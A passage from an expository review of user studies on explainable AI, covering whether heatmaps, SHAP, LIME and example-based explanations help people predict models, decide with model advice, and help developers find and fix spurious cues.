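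Ten participants predicted correctly 82 per cent of the time when the explanations were artificial images, and 92 per cent when they were ordinary photographs from ImageNet. They were also faster and more confident with photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a simple baseline. In a second experiment, with 23 people, those who knew this kind of network did no better than lay people. The photographs may have had an unfair advantage because the test images were also photographs, but Borowski and colleagues replied that users want to know how a network responds to natural images.

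*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested supporters' claim that feature visualization, unlike photographs, isolates what causes a unit to respond. Participants saw two versions of a photograph, each with a square patch covered in a different place, and predicted which would activate the unit more. They were right 60 per cent of the time with no reference images, 67 per cent with feature visualizations and 66 to 67 per cent with other reference images, including ordinary photographs. Always choosing the version in which the main object was less covered would have been right 63 per cent of the time. The visualizations therefore added little to common sense, and showed no advantage over photographs in conveying causes.

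*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the original task on nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses. Accuracy was about 80 per cent with photographs as explanations, and artificial images helped less on every network where they were tested. Units in larger and newer networks were no easier to predict than those in an Inception network almost ten years old. Accuracy fell sharply when the two test photographs activated the unit by more similar amounts. The high scores in these experiments therefore apply to the extremes of a unit's behaviour, and people understand much less about how it behaves in between.

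### How people use feature scores

These accuracy figures don't show how people reach their answers. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting a model's output from five facts, such as the acidity and alcohol content of a wine. When coloured bars showed how strongly each fact counted towards one answer or the other, all the students who saw them came to add up the bars by eye, concentrating on the longest.

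Other bars showed how much each fact mattered but not in which direction, and students responded to them in different ways. Some recalled earlier cases with similar values for the most important facts. Others guessed the direction of each bar from experience and added them up. A few ignored the actual amounts and looked for patterns in the bars alone, such as predicting one type of wine whenever vinegar mattered more than alcohol. This is a mistake because the importance of a fact depends on its value. Some became confused and ignored the bars.

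Bin Rawshan and colleagues then tested 335 people online, with and without the bars on the screen. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for bars that included a direction:

| Data | Bars visible during the test | Bars seen only in training cases | Bars never shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes | 85.8 | 79.7 | 68.4 |
| Forest types | 94.7 | 56.6 | 58.0 |
| Wine quality | 83.8 | 66.7 | 61.3 |

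People predicted the model's output best when they could see the SHAP bars, but they could do this without knowing anything about the model. SHAP scores sum to the difference between the model's output and an average, so adding up the bars nearly gives the answer. On forest types, the advantage disappeared entirely when people could no longer see the bars. Bin Rawshan and colleagues describe a lasting benefit from training as a general trend, but for SHAP bars, the difference between the last two columns was not statistically significant on any of the three data sets.

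They also fitted a computer simulation of each strategy to people's answers. Once the bars were gone, between 32 and 65 per cent of sessions, depending on the data, looked like attempts to recall the scores and add them up. Most of the others resembled the strategy of people who had never seen an explanation, which was to concentrate on the same few facts in every case.

### When explanations improved prediction

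The husky and fox tasks had the same format but very different results. Colin and colleagues put this down to a familiar limit of heatmaps, which show *where* the evidence is but not *what* it is. If the bright area is snow, people know what to look for in the next photograph. A bright ear helps less, because both species of fox have ears. They also used an automatic measure of visual similarity to compare the highlighted regions of the two classes in each task. The more similar the regions were, the less the heatmaps helped, and those for the two foxes were very similar. This supports their account, but there were only three tasks, and some other difference between the tasks could be responsible.

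Explanations also seem to work better with a few meaningful features, as LIME did on income data. Alqaraawi and colleagues cite experiments in which people predicted a linear model's apartment price estimates better when it had two features instead of eight and they could see its weights. They caution against generalising from this result because people could calculate the linear model's output with simple arithmetic, which is impossible with a deep network.

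The choice of examples matters as well. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues gave 46 people with technical backgrounds LIME or SHAP explanations of a network that sorted apartments into three price classes. In a trial run, people had relied on their own ideas about features such as the crime rate, so the researchers replaced the feature names with codes. SHAP explanations were significantly harder to understand for apartments close to the border between two classes. With both methods, people predicted the network's output better after they also saw explanations of its mistakes and of counterfactual cases. Since no group worked without explanations, the extra cases might have helped just as much by themselves. In Chandrasekaran and colleagues' experiment, practice cases with the network's answers raised accuracy by almost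 30 percentage points without any explanation.

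## Did explanations improve decisions made with a model's advice?

Someone who can predict a model's output may still make poor use of it. A loan officer who receives a model's recommendation has to decide whether to follow it, and the aim is to get the final decision right. One of the main arguments for explanations was that they would help people accept good advice and reject bad advice.

### What to compare

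Suppose a doctor working alone diagnoses 80 of 100 patients correctly, and a model working alone diagnoses 87 correctly. With the model's advice the doctor gets 84 right, and with advice and an explanation she gets 85. The advice added four correct diagnoses and the explanation added one, so a researcher who compared only the 85 with the 80 would overestimate the explanation's value. The hospital would have had more correct diagnoses if it had used the model by itself.

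Complementary performance means that a person and a model together are more accurate than either alone. In this example, they would need at least 88 correct diagnoses. The model is wrong about 13 patients, so if the doctor corrects six of its errors, she can wrongly overrule it at most five times. Overreliance means following a model's incorrect advice, and underreliance means rejecting its correct advice. To get the pair above 87, an explanation has to help the doctor tell correct advice from incorrect advice, because trusting the model more or less overall isn't enough.

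Beating the person alone is an easier standard, but it still matters where the law or ethics requires a human to decide.

### Apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, measured both how well people predicted a model's output and what they decided with its advice. In four experiments, 3,800 online workers estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum of either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some people saw the weights (a clear model) and others did not (a black box). The researchers constrained the two-feature and eight-feature models to give the same price for almost every apartment, so that only the presentation differed.

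The first experiment had 1,250 participants. After ten practice apartments, they saw twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction and then gave their own estimate. Another group worked without a model. The table shows averages for the ten ordinary apartments, in thousands of dollars:

| Model | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Gap between own estimate and the model's | Error of own estimate |
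|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, two features | 132 | 155 | 233 |
| Clear, eight features | 261 | 164 | 248 |
| Black box, two features | 206 | 144 | 232 |
| Black box, eight features | 239 | 151 | 234 |
| None | – | – | 331 |

People were much better at predicting the output of the clear two-feature model than that of any other, but they didn't follow its predictions more closely. Having any model reduced their errors by at least a quarter. How the model was presented made little difference, and people would have done even better by copying its predictions.

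The last two apartments were unusual. The researchers had invented one, a 726-square-foot apartment with three bathrooms and one bedroom. Both models added $350,000 per bathroom, so they badly overpriced it. People who could see this weight stayed closer to the inflated price than people with a black box did, although Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected them to notice the problem. The other apartment was real, with two bathrooms and one bedroom. People without a model estimated its price more accurately than people with one, and people with a clear model made larger errors than people with a black box.

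A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, gave much the same results. The third, with 1,000 people, measured reliance differently. Participants estimated every price before they saw the model and then revised their estimates. Their weight of advice was

|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|.

Someone who moves from $1.0 million to $1.2 million after seeing a prediction of $1.4 million has moved halfway to the prediction, which gives a weight of 0.5. Again, people followed the clear two-feature model no more closely than the eight-feature black box. But this time a clear model didn't make them worse at correcting the inflated prices.

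Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two reasons for the difference. In the third experiment, people had already looked at each apartment before a screen full of weights could distract them. In the first two, people could see their own guess of the model's prediction while giving their estimate, so an accurate guess of an inflated price may have pulled the estimate up.

The fourth experiment, with 800 people, left out the guessing step. It also gave half the participants a short warning when an apartment had an unusual combination of features. Without the warning, people's average estimate for the apartment with three bathrooms was $1.43 million with a clear model and $1.32 million with a black box. With the warning, it was $1.27 million with either model. This supports the idea that the weights had distracted people from the apartment itself.

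The participants were lay people who used a simple model for a few minutes, so the results don't show that clear models are useless. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used the visible weight on bathrooms to work out which apartments the model would misprice. Someone with more time to inspect the model could find the same fault.

### More trust or better judgement?

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, chose a task that people are very bad at. Online workers had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones that other workers had written for pay. A linear classifier was right 87 per cent of the time. Each group had 80 people, who judged 20 reviews each:

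| What people saw besides the review | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1 |
| The model's answer | 61.9 |
| The answer and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7 |
| The answer and a heatmap of the ten most heavily weighted words | 72.5 |
| The answer and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6 |

A heatmap without the model's answer helped only slightly. It didn't show whether a word counted towards "genuine" or "fake", and people seem to have learned what they did from the practice cases. One participant noticed that a fake review in the practice round used "my" and "I" a lot.

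When people also saw the model's answer, adding the heatmap raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points. This is a large benefit, but it could have come about in two ways. For a yes-or-no question,

accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − w),

where a is the model's accuracy, r is the share of its right answers that people accept, and w is the share of its wrong answers that they accept. If an explanation raises both r and w by the same amount d, accuracy changes by d × (2a − 1). With a model that is right 87 per cent of the time, ten points of extra agreement therefore add 7.4 points of accuracy, even if people have no idea which answers are wrong.

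The model was right 87 per cent of the time, and people who saw the heatmap followed it 78.7 per cent of the time. If they had chosen at random which answers to follow, they would have scored about 71 per cent (0.87 × 0.787 + 0.13 × 0.213). They scored 72.5 per cent, so how often they agreed with the model explains almost all of their accuracy.

Lai and Tan also tried a heatmap that highlighted random words, and it too made people follow the model significantly more often. People agreed with the model 78.7 per cent of the time with the real heatmap and 73.4 per cent with the random one, so they got something from the real heatmap's content. But they were easy to persuade, and even being told that the model was 50 per cent accurate, no better than chance, made them trust it more than being told nothing about its accuracy.

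### When the person and the model were equally good

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) listed eight results from earlier studies, on tasks from detecting fake reviews to predicting loan defaults. In every case the model alone beat the person and the model together. For example, people predicting incomes were right 65 per cent of the time alone and 73 per cent with the model, which scored 75 per cent by itself. This was a weakness in the studies, because a model so much better than its user may make few errors that the user can catch.

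They therefore chose cases on which people and models did about equally well. The tasks were to judge whether reviews of beers and books were favourable, and to answer questions from a law school admission test. The models were right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the law questions. There were about 100 online workers in each group, and they could earn bonuses for high scores. Everyone who got advice also saw the model's confidence. Some groups saw explanations as well:

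- words that LIME had picked out in favour of the model's answer;
- words in favour of each of the two most likely answers;
- an adaptive version, which gave both sides only when the model was unsure;
- explanations prepared by a person, which were the only kind available for the law questions.

On all three tasks, people with the model's advice were more accurate than either people or the model alone. On beer reviews, people were right 82 per cent of the time alone and 89 per cent when shown the model's answer and confidence. When they also saw the words LIME identified as supporting that answer, they were right 88 per cent of the time. No explanation, even one prepared by a person, significantly improved accuracy over showing the answer and confidence alone.

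This average combines two opposite effects. On beer reviews and law questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The first effect applies to many more cases, but the second can cancel it if it is larger per case. If a model is right 84 per cent of the time, a one-point gain on its right answers raises overall accuracy by 0.84 points, and a five-point loss on its wrong answers lowers it by 0.8.

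Book reviews were an exception. When the model was wrong about a book review, people who saw the words that led to its answer did 5 per cent better than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people found most of these mistakes obvious and may then have learned to rely on the model less.

The adaptive version made people agree less often with the model when it was unsure, but their accuracy didn't improve, perhaps because someone who rejects an answer still has to find the right one. Participants still liked it. On beer reviews, 70 per cent of those who saw the adaptive version prepared by a person said the model's help was useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only the model's confidence.

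Explanations don't always make people more likely to follow a model's advice. Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, asked 300 people to predict either whether a defendant would reoffend or whether someone had a high income. A third of them worked alone, a third saw a model's prediction, and a third saw both the prediction and an anchor, the if-then rule described earlier. People who saw anchors followed the model no more often than those who saw only its predictions.

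Seeing a model's predictions made people significantly more accurate at predicting incomes, and anchors added no further significant improvement. Neither helped significantly with predicting reoffending. Only 14 of the 200 people who had a model's predictions were more accurate than the model. Ten of them predicted reoffending without anchors, and three predicted it with anchors.

### Did it matter what the heatmap showed?

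If people use a heatmap to judge a model's advice, an obviously bad heatmap should make them suspicious of the advice. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) tested this in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* with 1,058 online workers who guessed people's ages from photographs. Everyone who got advice saw the same neural network's guesses, but the heatmaps differed. One group saw Integrated Gradients maps of that network, which mostly highlighted the eyes and lines in the face. Another saw maps of a second network, which had learned a spurious cue in the background's brightness. A third saw random blobs near the edge of the picture.

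| What people saw besides the photograph | Average error (years) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0 |
| The network's guess | 8.4 |
| The guess and its real heatmap | 8.0 |
| The guess and a heatmap from the network with the spurious cue | 8.5 |
| The guess and a random heatmap | 8.7 |
| The guess, presented as coming from an AI called Pat | 8.0 |

The heatmaps ranked in the order one would hope for, but the differences between them were not statistically significant. The experiment was large enough that it would usually have detected a difference of one year, but it could have missed a benefit of a few months. Still, giving the network a name and a picture worked as well as showing the real heatmap.

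The faulty heatmaps didn't significantly reduce trust either, even when the network's guess was poor. People rated the random ones 4.71 out of 7 for being reasonable and easy to understand, compared with 5.37 for the real ones. Some noticed that the random maps missed the face, and one of them explained that "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it".

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021), heatmaps did better. The researchers showed 320 lay people a photograph, a network's label for it and the network's confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some also saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM or from extremal perturbation, which searches for the small region that best supports the label. Others saw either a heatmap that marked the most eye-catching object without using the classifier, or the three most similar training images with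 the same label.

On ordinary ImageNet photographs, a program that accepted every label above a set confidence was right 80.8 per cent of the time. People who saw only the confidence were right 84.8 per cent of the time, and those who also saw a heatmap were right up to 88.8 per cent of the time. This is one of the better results for heatmaps in the literature, but the improvement probably had little to do with what they showed about the network, because people did about as well with a heatmap made without using the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that people with that heatmap rejected more labels in general, which helped them catch errors.

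The benefit disappeared when the labels were dog breeds. The program scored 81.1 per cent, and people did worse when they saw only the program's confidence or any of the heatmaps. Most people didn't know the breeds, and a heatmap over a dog's body doesn't show which feature distinguishes one breed from another. Only people who saw similar training images did better than the program, at 82.9 per cent.

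Nguyen and colleagues also reported results for a harder mixture, in which two thirds of the labels were wrong. Half of those wrong labels came from adversarial images, which the researchers had altered slightly to fool the network.

| What people saw besides the label | ImageNet, accuracy (%) | Dog breeds, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
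| Confidence and extremal perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Confidence and a heatmap that ignored the classifier | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Confidence and three similar training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

Similar training images were the most helpful explanation on ImageNet, where people could see, for example, that a bird in the photograph lacked the colours of the birds in the training images. On photographs of dogs, the same kind of explanation made people significantly less accurate than seeing only the model's confidence did. The training images often showed a breed that looked almost identical to the one in the photograph, so the difference was hard to see and a wrong label seemed right.

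### Doctors

Even specialists, who know what to look for, may gain little from a heatmap. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time alone, 87.7 per cent with a model's prediction and 88.5 per cent with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap. Only the improvement from the prediction was statistically significant. This was one of only eight studies in the review, about 16 per cent, rated as having a low risk of bias.

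Expertise doesn't prevent overreliance on AI. *Inequity in imaging* (2025), a statement from a subcommittee of the European Society of Radiology, cites studies in which wrong AI output led radiologists to wrong decisions about mammograms, lung nodules and chest images. *Can Vision-Enabled Large Language Models Interpret Selected Static Urologic Images?* cites a trial by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians became significantly less accurate when they used deliberately biased AI, for instance AI biased against elderly or obese patients. An explanation would be most valuable in cases like these, if it led the doctor to notice the error.

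### Hundreds of experiments together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either result.

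Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface for different tasks. The AI scored 73 per cent both on fake hotel reviews and on photographs of birds. People scored 55 per cent on the reviews by themselves and 69 per cent with the AI. On the birds, they scored 81 per cent by themselves and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves, which would fit the results on book reviews and dog breeds.

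The average may hide cases where explanations help. The experiments varied widely, and there were too few to test whether explanations work better with some kinds of AI than others. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 user studies and found that explanations made people feel they understood a model better, but the effects on measured understanding, trust and joint performance differed from study to study.

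A newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), is more favourable to explanations. It used AI agents to find experiments on generative AI and extract the results, and by October 2026 it covered 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. As before, people and AI together did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). This time, the improvement over people alone was significantly larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation.

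This is encouraging, but it compares different experiments, and those with explanations may have differed in other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues call the finding exploratory and say that it doesn't establish a cause. It also concerns improvement over people alone, which can come from greater trust in a good model as well as from better judgement. Dividing a task between the person and the AI was associated with better results, whether the pair was compared with people alone or with the better of the person and the AI. However, only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had assigned separate parts of the task in advance.

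## Could developers find and fix faults with explanations?

Explanations ought to help developers more than most people. A developer can study many explanations before anyone uses the model, and she needs to find a fault only once, while a doctor or loan officer has to judge the model's advice one case at a time. She may also know enough about machine learning to guess what could have gone wrong.

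### Snow, source tags and padding

Ribeiro and colleagues tested this with a classifier they had made faulty on purpose. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier, a weighted sum of features from an early layer of the Inception network, learned to predict "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light patch at the bottom of the picture.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course looked at ten new photographs with the classifier's predictions. The classifier was right on eight but misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it worked. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the questions again.

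| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the study had no control group that answered twice without explanations, so some of the change may have come from taking a second look. A later version of the task by Colin and colleagues had a control group and also found a benefit. However, the fault in the original study was easy to spot, since 12 students had thought of snow before they saw any explanation.

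Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues found a fault that nobody had planted. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), they computed LRP heatmaps for a neural network and an older kind of classifier, both trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. The neural network's heatmaps for horse pictures marked the horse and rider, but for some horse pictures the older classifier's heatmaps marked the bottom left corner, where a line of text named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. To test the explanation, the researchers changed the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the older classifier's score for "horse", and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

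Few developers will look through thousands of heatmaps, so Lapuschkin and colleagues automated part of the search:

1. Compute a heatmap for every picture of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Group similar heatmaps with spectral clustering, a method that looks for sets with strong links inside them and weak links between them.
4. Use the numbers that the clustering produces to judge whether the groups are clearly separate, and show those groups to a person.

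For the older classifier, the horse pictures fell into four groups. In the first, the explanations marked the horse and rider. In the second, they marked hurdles and other riding scenery. In the last two, they marked the source tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other.

The same procedure exposed a fault in the neural network. Software had padded the photographs to make them square. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers had missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand, but one group of aeroplane heatmaps clearly marked the borders. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. A person still had to recognise that the group was odd, but had only a few groups to look at.

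### Four planted faults

These successes don't show how often explanations miss a fault. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted four kinds and checked whether heatmaps revealed them:

- *A spurious background.* They put every bird in front of sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The trained network then classified 97 per cent of backgrounds "correctly" with no animal in them.
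- *Wrong labels.* They swapped the labels of 10 per cent of the training pictures.
- *Lost weights.* They replaced learned weights with random numbers, as in the earlier randomization tests.
- *Unfamiliar inputs.* They gave networks pictures of a kind that was not in the training data.

Heatmaps did well on the first fault. All 15 methods produced maps that resembled a reference map of the background alone, with similarities of 0.78 to 0.98 on a scale where 1 means identical. They did badly on wrong labels, because a picture's heatmap looked much the same whether its label was right or wrong. Heatmaps from Guided Backpropagation and similar methods again hardly changed when weights were lost. For unfamiliar inputs, some heatmaps looked normal even though the ranking of the pixels had completely changed.

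The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells classifiers of dog breeds. The testers saw photographs with the model's answers and heatmaps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. The table shows median ratings:

| Model | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
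| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Spurious background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong training labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Testers also firmly rejected the model with a randomized top layer and the model that had to classify unfamiliar breeds. But for every fault except the background, they mainly cited the model's wrong answers, and rarely the heatmaps. Developers can find faults like these without explanations. As Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, ordinary accuracy figures reveal lost weights.

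The spurious background is the fault that testers need an explanation to detect, and their judgments of it were mixed. Most read the heatmap correctly, saying that it had not highlighted the part of the picture they expected, but some still recommended the model. With Integrated Gradients, the median rating was the same as for the model with no fault. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people might rely less on the model's answers in a task they know nothing about.

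### Cues that nobody suspects

A developer who already suspects that a model relies on the background knows what to look for in a heatmap. In a follow-up, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues examined what happens when the developer has no such suspicion. They trained networks on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs, and linked one class to a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to pictures of other classes changed its prediction to the linked class for more than 85 per cent of them.

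When the developer does suspect the tag, she can compute the heatmap for a picture that contains it. The table compares plain gradient maps with an ideal map that marks only the tag:

| Pictures | Similarity, faulty model | Similarity, sound model |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Dogs | 0.71 | 0.76 |

The heatmaps marked the tag when the model relied on it, but they marked it almost as strongly when the model ignored it. For dogs, the heatmap matched the tag slightly better for the sound model than for the faulty one. A developer who saw the tag highlighted could easily reject a good model. TCAV gave fewer false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them specifically, but it missed the blur, which heatmaps also failed to reveal reliably.

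A developer who suspects nothing may look only at pictures without the tag, and a heatmap can't mark a tag that isn't there. For these pictures, heatmaps from the faulty and sound models had similarities of only 0.32 to 0.42 with three of the four methods, which is weak on the researchers' scale. The fault therefore changed the maps, but a developer normally has only one model and can't make this comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and argues that some methods may detect unknown cues, but it too compares explanations of models with and without the cue.

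Adebayo and colleagues also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. Some of them were warned about possible spurious cues, and everyone rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5 as before. These are the medians:

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
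| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV leaned towards rejecting the faulty model. The researchers conclude that none of the methods works for unsuspected cues. That is slightly harsh, since even without a warning, each explanation significantly lowered the faulty model's median rating, in the statistical sense, from 4 to 3. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and influential examples lowered the sound model's rating just as much.

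### Data scientists and their charts

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted incomes. Five used SHAP on a collection of decision trees. The other six used an additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature that a person can read directly.

The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they changed the age of 10 per cent of the high earners to 38, the average age, as a developer might when filling in missing values. The model's predictions therefore jumped at 38. Only four of the 11 participants questioned this. One wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, yet rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Several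 trusted the software because it was popular.

In a survey of 197 data scientists, about half saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. This group was less confident than the others that the model was reasonable. But they were no more likely to express suspicion of the model or the software, and they rated the model just as ready for deployment. For any one chart, at most 5.6 per cent of participants could accurately say what the scores meant.

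People read the additive model's charts more accurately than SHAP's, which supports Rudin's case for readable models, but people still trusted the additive model too much. Those with more experience of machine learning were more cautious about deployment. The study used tabular data and no neural networks, and participants had little time with the tools. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) reports more favourable results with a different tool. Most of its ten practitioners successfully used the tool to answer questions about a model, though they struggled with some of the background concepts. The paper recommends good tutorials even for experts, although Kaur and colleagues had also given their participants tutorials.

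### What companies did with explanations

Despite these problems, developers were the main users of explanations. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations, some 20 of whom did not yet use explanations. Organisations that used them did so mostly to let engineers check a model before release. The most common explanations were feature scores, usually Shapley values.

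Engineers at a company that analysed videos of drivers' faces used heatmaps to find that a detector for raised cheeks was relying on the mouth, because people tend to raise their cheeks when they smile. They could spot this fault because they knew which part of the face the detector should use. They could also work out the causes of some false alarms in small data sets, but found no useful way to combine heatmaps from 100 million video frames. An insurer tried influence functions, but they kept returning the same unusual drivers, whichever customer it asked about.

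Organisations generally judged an explanation by whether it matched their experts' views. At some lenders, analysts checked that a model used the same features a person would. This can catch a model that relies on strange features, but it only tests whether the explanation is plausible. An explanation can pass without being faithful to how the model reached its decision.

Few organisations showed explanations to the people affected. Some explanations clashed with experts' knowledge or took too long to compute, and some could have revealed private data. Developers may also be the wrong people to write explanations. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025), 194 participants on a graduate course designed explanations for a medical device, and most designed ones that nurses and patients would not understand.

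### From finding a fault to fixing it

An explanation may show a developer what is wrong but not how to fix it. The simplest repair is to change the data. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a classifier that distinguished posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It was 94 per cent accurate on the standard test, but it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. On ordinary web pages about the two subjects, its accuracy fell to 57.3 per cent.

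Ten online workers with no training in machine learning looked at LIME explanations of ten posts and crossed out words that seemed irrelevant. The researchers retrained the classifier without those words, once for each worker, and passed each new version to five more people. After three rounds, each version reflected about 11 minutes of work and 200 deleted words, and the classifiers did much better on a set of web pages. Nobody tried the same task without explanations, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from them.

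Deleting a word from every text is easy, but a cue in a photograph may appear anywhere. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, instead changed what the network is trained to minimise. A person marks the parts of each training example that should not matter, with Aₙd = 1 if feature d of example n is irrelevant and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

−Σₙ log pₙ + λ Σₙ Σd (Aₙd × gₙd)² + a small penalty on large weights.

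Here pₙ is the probability the network gives to the right label, and the gradient gₙd is the rate at which the sum of the log probabilities of all the classes changes with feature d. The first term falls as pₙ rises, and the second grows with the network's sensitivity to any feature a person has marked. Ross and colleagues usually set λ to 1,000. A marked pixel with a gradient of 0.03 then adds 1,000 × 0.03² = 0.9 to the loss, about as much as the first term adds when the right label has a probability of 40 per cent.

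Ross and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 99.6 per cent on the training images and 55 per cent on the test images. Without the squares, the same kind of network scored 96 per cent on the test. Both gradients and LIME showed that the network was using the squares, and they report that penalising the network for using them overcame the problem.

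The repair works only if someone has found the cue and marked it. In an experiment with tiny coloured images, it took about 1,000 marked examples, or 5 per cent of the data, though fifty were enough if every training step included some of them. The images obeyed two rules, one about the corners and one about the top row, and networks always learned the corner rule. When the researchers penalised networks for using the corners, they switched to the top row. Both rules were valid here, but a network that gives up one spurious cue could just as easily move to another.

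Ross and colleagues searched for unknown cues by training a series of networks, penalising each for relying on features that the earlier ones had used. An expert could then choose the network that relied on the most appropriate features. A small penalty doesn't prove that a network ignores a cue, though, because saturation can make the gradient small even when the network relies on that cue.

Idahl and colleagues describe two later methods. One lets people switch off features inside a text classifier, and the other uses influence functions to find wrongly labelled training examples so that someone can correct them. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) deals with networks that make predictions from a list of concepts. In six sessions, computer science students marked the concepts they considered spurious so that these could be removed before retraining.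 Marking concepts is easier than marking pixels, but it only works if the spurious cue is on the list.

### How quickly can someone find a fault?

Idahl and colleagues argue that most experiments leave out the time it takes to find a fault, because participants see only cases that contain it. They trained a language model on film reviews after removing every negative review that contained the word "movie". The model learned to treat "movie" as praise, and its accuracy on reviews with that word fell to 47.5 per cent, no better than guessing. But fewer than 3.3 per cent of the reviews contained the word. A developer who checked 20 randomly chosen explanations would have at best an even chance of seeing one that included it, and would then have to notice the problem.

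Choosing which cases to show developers matters as much as explaining them well. Ribeiro and colleagues had a program pick explanations that together covered as many important words as possible. Online workers who saw these explanations improved the classifier more than those who saw a random selection. For images, clustering heatmaps also helps developers choose which cases to examine.

There is still little direct evidence that explanations make debugging faster. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025), people judged a model's predictions with the help of similar examples. They took 12.93 seconds per case when the software chose more representative examples and 15.68 seconds when it used a standard method. This compares two kinds of explanation, so it doesn't show that either is faster than having none. People also rated both kinds less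 helpful when the model was wrong (about 3.2) than when it was right (4.4).

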